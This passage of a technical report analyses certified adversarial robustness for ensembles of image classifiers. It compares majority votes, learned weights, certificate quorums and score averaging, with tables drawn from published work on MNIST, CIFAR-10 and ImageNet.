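| MNIST, 1.58 (2-norm, exact training) | 43.52% | 42.71% | 88.14% | 88.19% | ≥ 4.7% |
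| MNIST, 1.58 (2-norm) | 43.34% | 42.87% | 87.73% | 87.99% | ≥ 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 60.86% | 62.79% | ≥ 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 28.29% | 28.32% | ≥ 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 (2-norm) | 46.05% | 37.07% | 54.39% | 57.40% | ≥ 15.3% |

The vote's certified accuracy is below the best member's in every row, by less than a point in six rows and by nine points in the last. Clean accuracy rises in six rows, by up to three points. So with independently trained members, voting reduces clean accuracy little or not at all, but it doesn't certify the extra inputs that would justify running three networks.

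A majority vote among independent members raises accuracy that is above one half and lowers accuracy that is below it, so voting can raise clean accuracy while lowering certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, if the members were independent and each matched the best one, voting would raise clean accuracy from 60.9% to 66.0% but lower certified accuracy from 46.4% to 44.7%. On MNIST at 0.1, three independent members at 95.6% would reach 99.4% by voting, but the actual vote stays at 95.6%, so the three networks must be failing on almost the same digits.

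Mangal and colleagues conclude that these members have "too much overlap and almost no diversity", which fits MNIST at 0.1 but not CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at least 12% of the images have exactly one correct certificate, so the members differ a good deal. The vote falls short because those images lack a second correct certificate. If half of them had one, the vote would reach about 49.5% and beat the best member.

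All these networks are also weak by current standards. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a single CIFAR-10 network, trained using a method called STAPS, that has 62.7% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 79.8% clean accuracy. Voting works better when members have certified accuracy above one half. A majority vote of three independent members at 62.7% would have 68.6% certified accuracy, though the MNIST results suggest that real networks may not be independent.

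### Can learned weights rescue the vote?

Unequal weights can give better members more influence over the vote. Mangal and colleagues learn the weights from labelled images by maximising a score that depends on the correct label's lead in the margin rule, C_y − U − C_j, where j is the strongest rival label. With the networks trained on leftovers, one member always received at least 94.8% of the weight, so these votes reproduce a single network.

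Mangal and colleagues' procedure gives a worse result than the best member in four of the 23 rows in their tables, although they say it "ensures" a result at least as good.

| Data and radius | Members trained on | Best member, certified | Learned weights, certified | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leftovers | 20.58% | 19.00% | 0.995 |
| MNIST, 0.1 (exact training) | Full data | 95.61% | 95.54% | 0.710 |
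| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Full data | 46.43% | 42.35% | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 (2-norm) | Full data | 46.05% | 42.12% | 0.995 |

The weighted vote never beats the best member. It equals the best member in 19 rows. In each of the other four, one member has more than half the weight, so the procedure chose the wrong member.

Another row must contain an error, because its certified accuracy exceeds its clean accuracy. For the weighted vote of the six MNIST networks trained on leftovers at radius 0.1, the row lists 95.54% certified accuracy and 61.68% clean accuracy. The first network has 99.6% of the weight, so the clean accuracy should be that network's 98.96%. The 61.68% is the equal vote's clean accuracy, probably copied by mistake.

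The tendency to pick one member comes partly from the score itself (derived here). If the lead Δ is positive, an image scores 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). If it is negative, the procedure first divides it by 100,000, so the image scores almost exactly 0.5. In the thought experiment, equal weights give a lead of 1/3 on 75 inputs:

- Equal weights: 0.75 × 0.583 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.562.
- All weight on A: 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.616.

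The procedure would therefore choose A alone, which certifies 50%, over a vote that certifies 75%. It gives more weight to large leads than to additional certified inputs, so its usual choice of a single network is weak evidence that adding the others wouldn't help.

The same score could explain the wrong choices, because a gradual search can get stuck once one member has nearly all the weight. Moving a little weight to another member then lowers the score, even if that other member is better. Differences between training and test images could also be the cause. Mangal and colleagues don't discuss these rows.

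With three members, this search is unnecessary. If every weight is below one half, any two members outvote the third, so the result matches an equal vote unless all three return different labels (derived here). A designer can measure the certified accuracy of each member and of the equal vote on held-out images, then use the best of the four.

### Asking for more than a majority

An ensemble can choose its label by an ordinary vote but require certificates from more than a bare majority of members before it certifies that label. Raising this certified quorum doesn't change clean accuracy. It can lower certified accuracy but not raise it, and it keeps the ensemble's certificate valid even if some members' certificates are false. For example, if four of five members certify "cat" and a software error makes one of those certificates false, the other three still return "cat" throughout the ball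 and win the vote.

The table, derived here, shows the effect for five members that each have 70% certified accuracy.

| Certificates required | Worst overlap | Independent members | Identical members | Best overlap | False certificates tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 83.7% | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 52.8% | 70% | 87.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 16.8% | 70% | 70% | 2 |

Tolerating one false certificate requires a higher quorum. If the members are identical, this doesn't reduce the share of inputs the ensemble certifies, but identical members would probably share the same software error. If the members are independent, the share falls by 31 percentage points. If all five members must agree, the ensemble can't certify a larger share than its members do on average, however much their certificates overlap.

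### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Ensembles can certify more if they use more than the members' labels and certificates. A similar gain is possible in votes that defend against tampered training data, such as Levine and Feizi's. When the attacker changes labels, the usual certificate assumes that one changed label may be enough to change a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) points out that using knowledge of the networks' internals instead of this worst-case assumption can give a tighter certificate.

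The common approach against perturbed inputs is to average the members' scores and certify the result as one classifier. The averaged classifier can certify an input at a radius where no member does (derived here). Suppose two linear members each score "cat" 0.3 above "dog", and each lead falls by at most 1 per unit of distance. Each member then has a certified radius of 0.3. If the leads fall fastest in perpendicular directions, the average lead falls by at most 0.707 per unit, so the averaged classifier has a radius of 0.3/0.707 = 0.42. At radius 0.4, neither member certifies the input, so a vote based on their certificates can't certify it either. If both leads fall fastest in the same direction, the averaged classifier's radius is also 0.3.

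*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) relies on this kind of cancellation. The method computes linear bounds on each member's scores and searches for weights that make the combined bound less sensitive to the input. According to the paper, equal weights may not achieve this when there are only a few members.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, give a general condition. For weights that add up to 1, the averaged classifier keeps the correct label within a 2-norm radius r if, for every rival label,

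length of the average gradient ≤ (average lead)/r − βr.

The gradient of a member's lead points in the direction in which the lead rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The number β limits how quickly a member's gradients can change. If the condition fails even with +βr in place of −βr, the classifier isn't robust at radius r. For linear members, β is 0 and the two conditions are the same.

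Yang and colleagues conclude that ensemble members need diverse gradients and large confidence margins. Strictly, the members' average gradient must be small, which is also possible if each member's gradient is small, but the researchers note that shrinking the gradients alone limits what the networks can learn.

The condition is more useful for training than for certification. Smoothing the scores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ guarantees β = 2/σ². Since a lead is at most 1, the sufficient condition can then hold only for radii up to σ/√2 (derived here). Certifying a radius of 1.5 this way would require σ above 2.1. For certification, Yang and colleagues instead average the members' scores and apply standard randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble. Their training method, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT), rewards diverse gradients and large leads.

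On CIFAR-10 at a 2-norm radius of 1.5, a single smoothed network had 21.9% certified accuracy and an ordinary average of three had 24.2%. Three networks trained with DRT reached 30.3%, so most of the gain came from training the members to work together. Yang and colleagues describe DRT as lightweight, but *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) disputes this. DRT takes networks already trained for, say, 150 passes through the data and trains them for another 150. It also needs more memory because it computes gradients with respect to the input images.

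### When averaging makes robustness worse

An averaged ensemble may certify more perturbations than all its members together, fewer than any single member, or something in between. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) analyses this with "S-Lipschitz" bounds. An ordinary Lipschitz constant limits only how fast a score can change, while an S-Lipschitz bound also accounts for direction by using the set S of possible gradients.

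Two small examples, derived for this report, show how the extremes arise. The scores are for "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the gap is the difference between the top two scores.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Members' gaps | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |

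In the first row, the members agree on "cat" but have different runners-up, so averaging lowers the score of each. In the second, they disagree about the label, and the ensemble is on the border between two classes. Petrov and colleagues prove that an average can't do worse than its worst member if all members have the same top label. But then the ensemble returns the same label as every member, so it can't correct their mistakes.

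They also limit the possible gain. For members with equally smooth scores and K classes, the ensemble's gap can exceed the best member's gap g by at most

(1 − g)/2 × (K − 2)/(K − 1).

With ten classes, averaging can increase a member's gap of 0.2 by at most 0.36, but a gap of 0.8 by at most 0.09, so it helps least where the members are already robust. With two classes, averaging cannot increase the gap at all.

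Petrov and colleagues tested this on networks that Horváth and colleagues had released. They smoothed each network separately and then averaged the results.

| Ensemble | Ensemble's gap above every member's | Ensemble's gap below every member's | Average gap, one member | Average gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0% of images | 3.9% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 6 networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
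| 6 networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 networks, ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.4% | 10.2% | 0.57 | 0.55 |

They conclude that in all four cases, someone who cares about robustness would be better off with one of the members than with the ensemble. Horváth and colleagues got larger certified radii from ensembles, but they average the members' scores before smoothing. Averaging reduces the random variation in the scores under noise, so the leading label wins on more noisy copies and the certified radius grows. If each member is smoothed first, smoothing has already averaged out much of that variation, leaving less for the ensemble to reduce.

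The average gap is also an imperfect measure of success, because it includes confidence in wrong labels. An ensemble that is less confident than its members on inputs they misclassify has a smaller average gap but may have the same certified accuracy. Petrov and colleagues make a related point about a CIFAR-10 image on which six networks are split between "horse" and "deer". The networks' gaps average 0.19, while the ensemble's is 0.007. People might also confuse the two animals in this image, so the ensemble's lack of robustness could be a sign of better calibration.

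A vote can certify such an image even when an average can't (derived here). At a radius small enough for all six members to certify their labels, none of the votes can change. The margin rule then certifies the winner of a four-to-two split, and a fixed tie-break keeps the result of a three-to-three split from changing. Conversely, an average can certify images on which no member has a certificate.

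### A 2026 ensemble with varied noise

More recent work still certifies the ensemble as one smoothed classifier. Jin and colleagues smooth a majority vote of randomly altered networks, and found that a penalty on the networks' weights modestly increased the certified radius on four datasets. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines five networks trained to differ from one another. For each network, a teacher network first produces softened labels, which show both the correct class and how similar the classes are. The amount of softening and the noise on the training images differ between the five networks.

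Sadig and colleagues combine the networks' probabilities in two ways. One is a weighted average that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. The other is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five networks' outputs, which a single extreme output can't move far. They compare CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier smoothed ensemble that also uses a weighted average. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At radius 0, this is how often the smoothed classifier is right without any perturbation.

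| Method | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 0 | σ = 1, radius 1 | σ = 1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76% | 37% | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 43% | 16% | 4% |
| CEAR, geometric median, same noise for all | 79% | 51% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| CEAR, weighted average, varied noise | 76% | 49% | 47% | 20% | 8% |

All three ensembles beat the single network at the larger radii without losing accuracy at radius 0. Varied noise helps most at large radii. A separate test under attack also lists clean accuracy, which is 75.0% for the single network, 80.2% for SWEEN, and 84.6% and 81.0% for the two versions of CEAR. On MNIST, the version with varied noise has 0.8 points lower clean accuracy than the single network.

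The experiment doesn't show how much of CEAR's advantage comes from having five members, because the single network in the comparison was trained without a teacher and there is no result for one CEAR member alone. The paper's formulas also use the same validation set to choose the weights and to measure certified accuracy, although five weights can't overfit much. CEAR with the weighted average took 162 seconds to run on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the single network took 33.

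A strong single model can certify more images than an ensemble. The larger LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 72/255, or about 0.28, while CEAR's best result at the smaller radius of 0.25 is 65%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LipNeXt was trained on additional images, but LipNeXt needs no noisy copies. However, Hu and colleagues found that without the extra images, making LipNeXt still larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy.

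### Training members to overlap

Mangal and colleagues left open how to train members with the right balance of diversity and overlap for a vote. No published experiment seems to have tested this for a query-access rule. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that the diversity methods it reviews had been tested only with attacks and came without certificates. DRT and CEAR provide certificates, but for averaged scores. MajorCert, the patch defence by Zhou and colleagues, comes closest to such a test, but part of its small gain may come from checks that a query-access rule can't make.

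Diverse gradients alone wouldn't be enough for a vote, because a vote gains nothing from an image that only one member certifies. A three-member vote can certify each image up to the second-largest of the members' certified radii for the correct label (derived here), so a suitable training method would increase that radius. A simpler version would assign each difficult image to two of the three members and let the third concentrate on others, as in the thought experiment. Each member would then have fewer difficult images to certify, but it is an open question whether it would certify more of those assigned to it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the vote needs a second certificate on only about another 3% of the images to match the best member.
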